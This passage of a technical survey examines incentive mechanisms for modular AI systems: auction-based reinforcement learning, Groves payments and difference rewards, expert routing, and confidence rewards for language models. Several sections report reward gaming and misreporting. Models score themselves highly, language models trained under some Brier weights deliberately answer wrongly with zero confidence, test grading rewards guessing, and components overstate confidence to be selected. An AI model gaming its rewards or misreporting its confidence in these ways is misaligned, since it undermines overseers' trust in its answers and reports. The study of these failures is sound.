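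The next test was a chain of six states. Two kinds of module moved the system left or right, and only reaching the right-hand end earned a reward, of 0.8. An attempt ended after 20 steps. Because networks draw their bids at random, even duplicates rarely bid exactly the same amount, so the researchers had to decide which bid each winner should pay and which the previous winner should receive. They compared three rules:

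| Payment rule | Previous winner receives | Current winner pays | Bids in the chain, with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Further from the Q-values than under the credit-conserving rule |
| Vickrey | Highest bid | Second-highest bid | Close to the Q-values, but "left" outbid "right" |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Close to the Q-values, and the fastest learning |

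The credit-conserving rule with duplicates worked best. The plain Vickrey rule, which is the one in the theorem, produced bubbles even with duplicates. Duplicates bid the same amount at the theorem's equilibrium, so all three rules give the same payments there, and the theorem can't be used to predict which of them will train well.

Random bids can create credit under the plain Vickrey rule. If two duplicates each draw a bid uniformly between 0.7 and 0.9, the higher bid averages 0.833 and the lower one 0.767, so each sale creates about 0.07 of credit on average. Over the 19 sales in a 20-step attempt, that comes to about 1.3, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal. Modules that move the system back and forth can profit from this credit without ever finishing the task.

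Small bidding errors can reverse the choice of module. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, going right from the state two moves from the goal is worth 0.792. Going left is worth almost as much, 0.776, because the system can still turn round and reach the goal later. If the module that goes left bids 0.02 too much, it loses very little, but the error would send the system the wrong way. A test of such a system should therefore check the order of the bids as well as their distance from the true values.

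Without duplicates, the credit-conserving rule also failed in the chain. Each module's revenue was only the second-highest bid at the next step, so values shrank rapidly with distance from the goal, and the bids fell almost to zero.

Another test shows that a system can fail even when every module truthfully bids its assigned payoff. The system has two main states, and the best plan is to alternate between them for a reward of 0.5 per step. In the second state, one module can earn 0.5 by returning to the first, and another can earn 0.3 by staying put. Under the credit-conserving rule without duplicates, the module that returns sells the first state for nothing, because only one module places a positive bid there and the second-highest bid is zero. Its turn is therefore worth 0.5 to it. The module that stays receives a second-highest bid of 0.5 at the next step, so its turn is worth 0.3 +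 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.8. It always outbids the module that returns, and the system earns 0.3 per step. Duplicates fix this by raising the price of the first state to its full value.

Chang and colleagues also applied the credit-conserving version to larger tasks. In one, they rotated images of handwritten digits by 60 degrees in either direction and shifted them in one of four directions. The system had to undo these changes by choosing two of six transformations in sequence, so that a fixed classifier could recognize the digit. It earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its mean return was 0.933, with a standard deviation of 0.014. This is good evidence that the auctions can train a working system on as many as 240,000 different images, but weaker evidence that the modules bid truthfully, because the system succeeds whenever the right modules bid highest, whatever the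 amounts.

The researchers also found that the auction system adapted faster than an ordinary PPO learner when the reward moved from one goal to another in a two-room maze. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested this advantage in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, using a three-step task in which only the last step changed. The auction system adapted 13.9 times more efficiently than PPO. They attribute this to separate feedback for each module, which lets one decision change without disturbing the rest. They prove that some methods that learn action values one step at a time also keep feedback separate on tasks without cycles, whereas policy-gradient methods applied to the whole system do not. The advantage could therefore exist without truthful bids, or without an auction.

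### Economies of programs and language models

Some newer systems don't train the bidders. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a market of fixed programs, each of which maps an observation to an action and a bid. Training changes only how much money each program has, and a program can't bid more than it has. The winner pays the previous winner and collects the reward and the next winner's payment, as in the Hayek machine.

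A program here can't decide to misreport, but selection can favor programs whose bids misstate what a turn is worth. Suppose a turn is worth 10 and winners pay their own bids. A program that bids 12 loses 2 each time it wins, until it runs out of money. One that bids 10 breaks even, and one that bids 9 earns 1 if nobody outbids it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging winners a small rent to stop programs from holding on to the right to act. With that rent, a program that bids exactly 10 would slowly run out of money, and the survivors would bid a little less than the turn is worth. They say a designer could use a Vickrey auction instead, and they list convergence and optimality among the open questions.

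They also propose a "wide" market, in which the state consists of many goods and each module buys only the goods it needs, so it doesn't have to estimate the value of the whole state. They don't specify how to calculate prices when goods complement or substitute for one another, and they assume a procedure that finds an equilibrium. They show that a market of this general kind can reproduce the calculations of a neural network, but not that its payments would lead to the right weights.

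Language models can also be the bidders. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that models could bid for the right to add a step to a shared chain of reasoning, with human feedback as the final reward. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) build a similar economy and describe it as a generalization of the Hayek machine. The agents all use the same frozen language model, but each has its own prompts, bid and wealth. One prompt determines when the agent can take part in an auction, and another determines what it does if it wins. Successful agents become richer and produce mutated versions of themselves. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* lists mathematics, finance, scientific research and hardware design among the areas where the researchers have applied the system.

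Because the language model is frozen, the economy learns by changing the population of agents. Whatever preferences the underlying model might have, an incentive guarantee for this system would have to show that selection favors agents with accurate bids. Good results on mathematics problems would not establish this, for the same reason as with the digits.

Modules can also misreport each other's value. *BitTensor* (Steeves, Shaabana and McAteer, 2020) proposes a network of models that score their peers, and gives new tokens to models with high scores. A model can raise its own income by scoring itself highly, but each model has a fixed total of points to distribute. If it gives a peer too few, it loses access to that peer's output, which raises its prediction loss. A peer's accurate score is the damage that removing it would do, which a simulation can calculate without relying on any model's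 report.

Steeves and colleagues simulated models that followed the gradient of their combined payoff. When a unit of prediction loss mattered at least ten times as much as a unit of token income, the resulting ranking correlated with the accurate one. When the two mattered equally, every model gave all its points to itself, and the ranking became uniform. They also proved that following the gradient is a no-regret strategy in this setting, so the models that gave themselves all the points were learning correctly from a payoff that rewarded misreports.

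### Hypotheses held to their promises

An internal auction can also give a useful guarantee about the whole system without assuming that its parts want anything. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies an agent that faces a long series of decisions and lacks the computing power to work out the best option each time. The bidders are hypotheses, which are just functions that output a recommended option and a promised reward between 0 and 1.

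In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts its bid as an estimate of the reward. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that starts with nothing or loses everything will eventually get a chance.

Suppose the agent can choose between a guaranteed 0.4 and a bet that pays the value of a distant binary digit of π, which the agent has no time to calculate. If such digits are effectively random, the bet pays 0.5 on average.

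- A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.9 loses about 0.4 each time it can afford its full bid, and runs out of money.
- One that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 gains about 0.01 each time, so it can keep bidding.
- One that recommends the certain option and promises 0.4 always keeps its promise, but the second hypothesis outbids it.

The agent therefore learns to bet, although a standard Bayesian theory would only tell it to calculate the digit.

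The agent provably doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run, because money enters the system only through rewards and allowances, and no hypothesis can spend more than it has. The winning bids therefore can't add up to more than the rewards plus the allowances. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. The allowances over a million rounds then add up to about 24, so the agent's average overestimate is at most 0.000024.

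The allowances also prevent the agent from ignoring a good hypothesis forever. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited total over time, so if one keeps promising more than the agent's estimate but lacks the money to bid that much, it must have lost an unlimited amount when the agent tested it. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets both requirements a boundedly rational inductive agent. They prove that if one option always guarantees some reward, and the agent can efficiently identify that option and the guaranteed amount, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that amount.

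"Eventually" can mean a very long time. Under the same schedule, the hundredth hypothesis would need more than 10^1,700 rounds to accumulate 0.4 from its allowance alone. Other schedules are faster, but the theorem gives no useful limit on how long this takes. The theorem also covers only the reward in the current round, not the effects of a choice on later decisions.

The winner pays its own bid in this auction, but Oesterheld and colleagues remark that a second-price auction would work just as well. Incentive compatibility makes little difference here because the hypotheses don't adjust their promises to the auction's rules. Accurate estimates come from having many hypotheses, including some that promise slightly less than an option is worth, and from penalizing those that promise too much. A designer who wants this guarantee needs a broad enough set of hypotheses and repeated tests of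 each, but doesn't have to work out any hypothesis's goals.

### Agents as coalitions

Coalitional agency is an informal proposal that applies similar ideas to agents in general. It treats an agent as a coalition of subagents, each with its own beliefs and goals, and each possibly made up of smaller subagents. The standard way to combine several utility maximizers is to maximize a weighted average of their utilities. But if the only way to learn a subagent's utilities is to ask, the subagent may gain by lying. According to the proposal, subagents would therefore want to make decisions through an incentive-compatible procedure.

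It suggests using prediction markets to combine the subagents' beliefs and an auction like that of Oesterheld and colleagues to choose between their plans. Voting would settle disagreements about values, because no later observation can show which values were right.

The argument for the auction is that a rational subagent would never bid more than the reward it expects. This is a reason to expect that subagents won't overbid, but not that they'll bid truthfully, because a rational bidder that pays its own bid will usually offer less than it expects to earn. The variety of promises limits this problem when the hypotheses are fixed, but strategic subagents could all lower their bids at once.

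The proposal's best-known example of an incentive-compatible procedure has a similar weakness. One person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, the cutter likes both equally, and the chooser cares only about chocolate. An honest cutter would make two pieces they value equally. But a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chooser takes the first piece, which leaves the cutter with almost three quarters of the cake. The procedure guarantees each person at least half by their own standards, but it does not make honesty a dominant strategy for the cutter.

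Coalitional agency also makes much stronger assumptions about the parts than the earlier systems. A subagent needs goals, beliefs about the other subagents and the ability to act on both. Otherwise it would have no reason to lie, and the guarantee would serve no purpose. Holland's classifiers and Oesterheld and colleagues' hypotheses have none of these. A language model acting as one module among several might have all of them, but its designers would need more evidence of this than its bids.

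## What can a mechanism add when all modules are trained on one loss?

Most systems with several learned modules have no internal market. End-to-end training computes one loss from the system's final output and uses backpropagation to get that loss's gradient for every module. Every module therefore has the same assigned payoff, the negative of the loss. Groves designed his payments to give managers with different interests a common payoff, so it isn't obvious what the payments could add when the modules already have one.

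### The Groves payment and the gradient

Write L for the system's loss and count −L as total welfare. A Groves payment brings module i's payoff to

uᵢ = −L − hᵢ,

where hᵢ is the term that module i can't affect. Differentiating with respect to module i's parameters, θᵢ, removes hᵢ and leaves

∂uᵢ/∂θᵢ = −∂L/∂θᵢ.

End-to-end training already takes a step up this gradient, so adding Groves payments does not change any exact gradient update, whatever h the designer chooses.

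The designer does have to make h independent of the module. In a chain, later modules use the outputs of earlier ones, so a term based on module 3's actual output also depends on module 1. A valid h for module 1 requires a separate run that doesn't use module 1's output.

### Difference rewards

Computer scientists reached the same formula while looking for good rewards for learning agents. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, place a learner at each router of a network and ask what each should maximize so that traffic as a whole flows well. If each learner minimizes only the cost of its own traffic, all of them can end up worse off. In one example, six drivers split equally between two routes, and each trip has a cost of 83. When a new link road opens, the first driver to switch to it lowers their own cost to 81 but adds 28 to the combined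 cost of the other five. Once no driver can gain by switching, every trip has a cost of 92.

A difference reward prevents this. It equals the performance of the whole system minus what it would have been without the participant, or with a default action in place of the participant's own. The driver who switches lowers their own cost by 2 and raises the others' by 28, so the driver's difference reward falls by 26, the same amount that total cost rises. In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations, costs per packet were up to 32% higher when routers minimized their own traffic's costs than when they used rewards designed on these principles.

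*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the difference reward is the VCG payoff with absence as the default action. The two can differ in size because the Clarke charge is calculated with the other participants reorganizing after the removal, while a difference reward usually holds their actions fixed. Suppose one module does a job worth 10 while an equally good spare sits idle. Removing the module lowers the total by 10 if the other actions are fixed, and by nothing if the spare can take over. Both versions give the module the same gradient, because the total they subtract, the one without the module, doesn't depend on what the module did.

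### Less noise, same direction

The subtracted term matters when training has to estimate the gradient from sampled actions. A policy-gradient update multiplies (reward − baseline) by ∇log π(action), and the Clarke term can serve as the baseline. Its average contribution is the baseline times

Σ π(a)∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The average update stays the same, but single updates can scatter around it much less.

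In a simple example, one module adds 0 or 1 to the team's score with equal probability, and the other modules together add 0 or 20, also with equal probability. If the module's one parameter is the log-odds of adding 1, its average update is 0.25 with both the shared score and the difference reward. The update's standard deviation is 7.25 with the shared score and 0.25 with the difference reward, so an equally precise estimate from the shared score would take 841 times as many samples. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls this signal-to-noise ratio "learnability" and finds it usually far better for difference rewards than for a shared reward.

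Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid choosing a default action. They train a critic to estimate the team's future reward for each action one module could take, with the other modules' actions held fixed. The baseline is the average of these estimates, weighted by the module's action probabilities. It depends on the module's policy but not on the action drawn, so its effect on the gradient still averages to zero. In battles from the video game StarCraft, this method performed better on average than other multi-agent actor-critic methods.

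*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to pairs of language models. A Thinker writes reasoning, which a Solver reads before answering a mathematics problem. The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. The paper proves that subtracting the solo score leaves the average gradient unchanged, and reduces its variance if the solo score is a better baseline than zero.

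The results are mixed, as one might expect from a change that affects only noise. In the main comparison, the credit raised accuracy on the MATH500 problem set by 1 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for all four models. On the much smaller AMC23 set, three models improved, but the fourth fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used extra computation to score the solo answers.

Li and colleagues say their credit discourages free-riding, because a Thinker whose reasoning made no difference gets zero instead of a share of the reward. But their theorem implies that the credit can do little to discourage it, since with a shared reward the updates for useless reasoning already cancel out on average. If training with the credit gives a different result, the cause must be the lower noise or the rescaling they apply to the credit before using it.

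The separate run does give the designer information that the shared score can't. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares two systems in which two modules each output 0 or 1 at random. The score is module 1's output in one system and module 2's in the other. Both systems produce the same distribution of scores, so nobody could tell from the scores alone which module matters. A designer who wants to discard useless modules could find out by replacing each module's output and checking whether the score changes.

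### Training as a game

Game theory might still help to explain where shared-loss training ends up. Schuurmans and Zinkevich (2016), in *Deep Learning Games*, turn the training of a neural network into a game with three kinds of player:

- **Protagonists.** One at each unit chooses the weights on that unit's incoming connections. They all have the same payoff.
- **An antagonist.** For each training example, it chooses a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) that never rises above the loss curve. Its payoff is the loss according to that line, so its best choice touches the curve at the network's current output. The protagonists' payoff is the antagonist's with the sign reversed.
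- **Zannis.** Named after the servants of Italian comedy, they choose similar lines for each unit's activation function, the curve that turns the unit's summed input into its output.

The straight lines make each protagonist's payoff linear in its own weights. A linear payoff with zero slope is flat everywhere, so no change to those weights, however large, would improve it. Schuurmans and Zinkevich use this to prove that the game's Nash equilibria correspond one to one with the critical points of training, where the gradient is zero. If the weights have limits, the equilibria also include points where following the gradient would only move weights past their limits.

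Their theorem requires a convex loss and smooth activation functions. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (Balduzzi, 2016) studies a related game for networks of rectifiers, which output zero when their input is negative, and proves that training converges to a critical point at a rate that depends on the units' regret.

A critical point can be a poor solution. Suppose two units in a row, with weights w₁ and w₂, should turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. The loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². When both weights are 0, changing either one alone keeps the product at 0 and the loss at 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, although changing both weights to 1 would reduce the loss to 0. Schuurmans and Zinkevich acknowledge that several players together can sometimes improve on an equilibrium, and they don't expect their algorithms to find a global optimum.

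The units have no dominant strategies either. The best w₁ is 1 if w₂ is 1, but 0.5 if w₂ is 2.

The game's practical benefit was a new training method. Schuurmans and Zinkevich gave each protagonist an algorithm called regret matching, which shifts towards choices that would have done better in the past. On images of handwritten digits, networks trained this way made fewer test errors than those trained with standard methods, and the algorithm set 32%, 26% and 63% of the weights in a network's three layers to zero.

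### When a shared payoff leads to the wrong convention

Gradient training often escapes a point like w₁ = w₂ = 0, because a small disturbance to both weights can start it moving downhill. Other poor equilibria are stable. Suppose two modules earn 10 if both use convention X, 5 if both use Y, and 0 otherwise. If they use X with probabilities p and q, their expected score is

10pq + 5(1 − p)(1 − q).

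The slope is 15q − 5 with respect to p and 15p − 5 with respect to q. If both probabilities start at 0.4, training pushes them up to 1 and the modules get 10. If both start at 0.3, training pushes them down to 0 and the modules get 5 from then on. These conventions differ in value, unlike the two equally good codes for rain, but neither is dominant because each module still does best by matching the other. Groves payments can't help because h doesn't affect the slopes.

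A VCG mechanism would avoid the problem by comparing the total reported value of each combination and selecting X for both modules. Shared-loss training has no such step, so the dominance theorem doesn't apply to modules that act directly instead of reporting values.

How bad an equilibrium can be depends on how the modules' contributions combine. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) describes systems that pay each participant its marginal contribution, which it notes is the same payoff as Wolpert and Tumer's. Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that every equilibrium of such a system achieves at least half the best possible total if extra contributions never reduce the total and each adds less when the others already do more. Conventions violate the second condition, because a module adds nothing unless the other one matches it. If the score for Y were 0.01 instead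 of 5, it would still be an equilibrium for both modules to use Y, but they would achieve only a thousandth of the best total.

### Gradients as prices

*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) applies Groves payments to modules that choose actions directly. A planner computes the gradient of the system's loss with respect to each module's action and sends the module the negative of that gradient as a price. The module subtracts its own marginal cost, which the planner doesn't know, from this price and adjusts its action in the direction of the result.

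The paper's December 2025 abstract claimed dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC) for these gradient signals. The November 2026 version instead claims that the only Nash equilibrium is the global optimum, and says that this does not amount to DSIC.

Grassi's own example shows why the weaker claim is the right one. Two modules choose amounts x₁ and x₂ that should add up to a target, say 10, and module 1 has a private cost of λx₁². The total loss is

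(x₁ + x₂ − 10)² + λx₁².

If λ is 1, module 1's best choice is 5 when module 2 contributes 0, and 0 when module 2 contributes 10. Module 1 therefore has no dominant action, because its best choice depends on what module 2 does. But if the modules take turns choosing their best responses, starting from x₂ = 0, module 1 chooses 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, while module 2 approaches 10. They converge to the optimum, where module 2 contributes 10 and module 1 contributes 0, with no penalty.

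This result needs a total loss that is smooth and strictly convex in all the actions jointly. The modules' sets of possible actions must also be convex, and the optimum must not lie on their boundary. Convexity in each action separately isn't enough. The loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² is convex in either weight when the other is fixed, yet it has the bad equilibrium at zero. Ordinary neural networks fail the condition in the same way, and a choice between conventions X and Y fails it because there are no intermediate options.

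When the modules move at once, their steps must also be small enough. In the example, a step size of 0.4 works if only one module moves, but if both move, they overshoot by more each time. The limit for simultaneous moves is about 0.38 and depends on λ, so the planner needs at least an upper bound on how steeply private costs can rise.

This mechanism also needs private costs to be useful. Grassi notes that if all costs are public and the planner can assign actions, the system is just distributed computation. Most networks trained by a single developer fit that description. A planner who wanted DSIC could instead ask module 1 to report λ, then calculate the best actions and apply a Groves payment, but Grassi leaves this version to later work.

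### Auctions without strategic bidders

An auction can be a useful algorithm even when the bidders have no interests of their own. Mixture-of-experts models contain many modules, called experts, and send each token (a word or part of one) to only a few of them. A router scores how well each expert suits each token. If every token goes to its highest-scoring expert, some experts can be overloaded while others get too little training.

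BASE layers, which Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2021, solve this with an auction algorithm developed by Dimitri Bertsekas. During training, the algorithm gives every expert the same number of tokens while making the total score as high as possible. Here is a case with two experts that have room for one token each:

| Token | Score with expert 1 | Score with expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 |
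| B | 8 | 2 |

The algorithm bids for each token in turn. Each bid raises the price of the token's best expert by the gap between its best and second-best options, plus a tiny amount. Token A's bid raises the price of expert 1 to about 3. Token B's value for expert 1, minus the price, is then 8 − 3 = 5, against 2 for expert 2, so its bid raises the price by another 3, to about 6. This makes expert 2 the better option for token A. The final assignment, with token A on expert 2 and token B on expert 1, scores 14, compared with 11 for the reverse.

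This algorithm calculates bids from the scores by a fixed rule, and the prices never enter the loss. Training therefore doesn't favor lower scores as a way to keep prices down, whereas a strategic bidder might understate its scores for that reason. The auction only needs to find a good assignment, which doesn't require incentive compatibility.

The router's scores improve through a separate signal. The network multiplies an expert's output by a number that rises with its score, so training raises the score if that output reduces the loss. This directly corrects only the score of the expert that received the token. The other experts' scores can stay wrong, as can the bids of modules that never win.

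Other designs discourage crowding with an extra loss term. In the Switch Transformer, a model from Google in 2021, this term is

αN Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it, and α is 0.01. Training treats fᵢ as fixed, so the slope with respect to Pᵢ is αNfᵢ. This works like a toll that rises with an expert's load. With four experts, the toll is 0.016 for one that receives 40% of the tokens and 0.008 for one that receives 20%. A Clarke charge would instead reflect the harm to displaced tokens. For token B in the example it would be 3, the score that token A loses by moving to expert 2.

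A loss term that penalizes uneven use of experts can pull the router away from the choices that would be best for the main task. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 language model, mostly avoids this by adding a separate adjustment to each expert's routing score, which it lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises when the expert is underused. The adjustment affects which experts receive a token but not how much weight their outputs get. It therefore acts like a price for using each expert, while the main loss still trains the routing scores.

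### Where conflict returns

Modules are trained toward the same objective only if each receives the full gradient of the same loss. Engineers sometimes stop a gradient on purpose, so that training treats one module's output as fixed when computing the gradient of a later loss. Suppose an early module outputs a number x and has a loss of (x − 1)², while a later module that uses x has a loss of (x − 3)². End-to-end training settles at x = 2, with a total loss of 2. If the engineers stop the gradient from the later loss, x settles at 1 and the total loss is 4, because the early module's training leaves out its effect on the later module. The engineers could restore the missing gradient with a Groves payment or by removing the stop.

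Adversarial training gives modules conflicting objectives on purpose. In a generative adversarial network, a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real, and a generator is trained to produce fake images that raise that estimate. The discriminator's usual loss is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, but the accurate probability keeps changing as the generator trains.

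Gradient training may not settle in such a contest. If one module adjusts x to lower the product xy while another adjusts y to raise it, the equilibrium is at x = y = 0. But when both modules update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, x and y move away from the equilibrium, and after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far from it as when they started.

Monderer and Shapley's theory of potential games gives a test for a common interest. Two modules with smooth payoffs u₁ and u₂ are in effect maximizing one shared function, called a potential, exactly when

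∂²u₁/∂x₁∂x₂ = ∂²u₂/∂x₁∂x₂

for all their actions. With a shared loss, the two sides are identical. In the contest over xy, one is −1 and the other is 1. *The outcomes of generative AI are exactly the Nash equilibria* (2024) shows that conflict can also arise without an adversary. It gives each layer of a network its own penalty plus a cost for departing from the signal it receives. With three or more layers, there may be no single function that all the layers' best responses maximize.

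Separate ownership brings back the problem that Groves set out to solve. Suppose a vendor can spend x² on its module to raise a system's value by 4x. A fixed fee gives the vendor no reason to spend anything. If the vendor receives half the improvement, it chooses x = 1, for a net gain of 3. If it receives the whole improvement, minus a charge it can't affect, it chooses x = 2, and the net gain rises to 4. The system's operator doesn't need to know the vendor's costs or access the module's parameters. Here the payment changes what the module learns, because the vendor would otherwise train it for something else.

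Extra rewards for individual modules can accidentally create conflict. They are harmless if each depends only on the module's own action, as Grassi's private costs do, because the system then behaves as if they were part of the shared loss. But *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) gives a planner credit based on the contributions of the worker agents it directs. A worker's contribution is the accuracy of the final answer minus the accuracy with that worker masked out, and the planner's credit is proportional to the average contribution, with negative ones counted as zero. The planner therefore gets credit when one worker introduces an error and another repairs it, but none when neither worker makes a difference to a correct answer. This part of its reward favors plans that produce errors and then fix them.

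Li and colleagues also test a reward based on how the Thinker and the Solver each rate their own contribution and the other's. The ratings determine a weight for each module, and the two weights add up to about 1. The module with the larger weight gets a larger bonus if the answer is right and a larger penalty if it is wrong. Before normalization, moving 0.1 of the weight to a module changes its reward by 0.02. If the pair's answers are right 80% of the time, a module whose ratings shift that much weight to itself gains 0.012 on average, and the other module loses the same amount, whatever either of them contributed.

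## When does a component gain by overstating its confidence?

Many systems use confidence reports from their components. A language model may output a probability that its answer is correct, and a system that runs several models may use these probabilities to choose which answer to rely on. The component's type is then its chance of being right, and any higher reported confidence is an overstatement. Whether the component gains by overstating depends on what else the report affects. It never gains if a strictly proper score is the only consequence. Under the Brier score, for example, overstating by d lowers the expected score by d².

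### Confidence that affects only a score

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q as well, and subtract its squared error:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

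p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence is therefore q = p. The model's expected reward is then p², which is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

The second part fails if the Brier score is the whole reward. An honest model then earns −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1, so a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence scores as well as an answer that is certain to be correct. The extra point for a correct answer prevents this only if the score doesn't outweigh it. With a weight of 2 on the squared error, the honest model earns p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On those questions, it would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Using the logarithmic score instead, with a weight of 1, has the same effect whenever p is below about 0.65, even though that score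 is also strictly proper.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to make the answers less certain. They also trained the model separately on mathematics problems. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

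| Training reward | Accuracy, reading questions | Calibration error, reading questions | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

Adding the Brier term to the reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the model trained with the Brier term on reading questions had a calibration error of 0.21, against 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone. The reward accounted for most of the improvement. Prompting the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error on the reading questions only to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 even without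 such reasoning.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the Brier-trained model had reported 62.1%, its overall accuracy, for every reading question, its calibration error would have been zero and its average squared error about 0.235. Its actual squared error was only a little better, at 0.21. Calibration error also compares confidence with how often the answers were correct, so a low value shows that the reports were accurate but may not show whether they matched a belief inside the model.

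### When training finds the wrong answer on purpose

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models learn to answer wrongly when the reward favors it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with several rewards. These are its accuracies on reading questions with some of the sources missing:

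| Training reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a weight of 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. This fits the theory, since more of the hard questions are ones the model is likelier to get wrong than right. In some cases it ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

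The same reward had almost no effect on one set of mathematics problems and drove accuracy to nearly zero on another. The formula therefore showed which behavior would increase the reward, but not whether training would produce it. Because the reward changed the quality of the answers, the model's stated confidence could still be perfectly accurate, and a designer who checked only calibration would miss the problem.

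### Rewards for guessing

Even when a test doesn't score confidence, a model can express doubt by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of language models discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. The paper proves that declining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined were graded this way. Developers who optimize their models for these tests may therefore favor models that guess.

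They suggest telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. For a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

Grading is only one cause of confident errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show that learning to predict the next word already leads to errors on facts that don't appear repeatedly in the training data.

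Tan and colleagues show that averaging the penalties for guessing over many thresholds produces a reward for accurate confidence. Suppose a grader draws a threshold t between 0 and 1, with probability density 2(1 − t), and counts the model as answering only if its stated confidence q is above t. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² on average and a wrong one earns −q², which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

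Some components express uncertainty by assigning a probability to each possible answer, and the system then draws one answer according to those probabilities. If a correct draw earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is the probability assigned to the correct answer. This is the improper score from the rain example, under which claiming certainty earned more. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a simple correction, subtracting the probability assigned to the drawn answer from the reward. The average policy-gradient update then equals half the gradient of the Brier score.

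Suppose answer A is correct 70% of the time and answer B is correct the other 30%, and the component assigns probability p to A. Without the correction, the expected reward rises with p at a constant slope of 0.4, so training pushes p to 1. With the correction, the slope is 1.4 − 2p, so training stops at p = 0.7.

The correctness reward has no such effect on a confidence that the model states separately, because that number doesn't enter the reward. Damani and colleagues asked their correctness-trained model for its confidence only after training. On the reading questions, the stated confidence had an average squared error of 0.37, equal to the model's share of wrong answers, as if the model had claimed certainty every time. The original model was already overconfident, and the reward didn't penalize this. In the terms used earlier, the model had no de facto incentive to overstate its confidence,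 because every possible report earned the same reward.

Making accurate confidence earn the highest reward may not be enough if misreporting lowers the reward only slightly. Tan and colleagues also tried a strictly proper reward under which a model that is right half the time loses only about 0.005 by claiming 70% confidence and 0.009 by claiming 30%. Damani and colleagues' reward, which uses a Brier term, deducts 0.04 for either error. On one set of mathematics problems, models trained with the smaller penalties were only slightly less overconfident than those trained on correctness alone, while those trained with the Brier term were well calibrated.

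### When confidence decides who is selected

A proper score makes honesty best only when it is the whole payoff. Suppose a system selects the component with the highest stated confidence, and being selected is worth b to that component. The benefit might be a share of the final reward, for example, or more influence on the answer. If the Brier score has weight w, a component that overstates by d loses wd² on average. Overstating therefore pays if it gets the component selected and

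b > wd².

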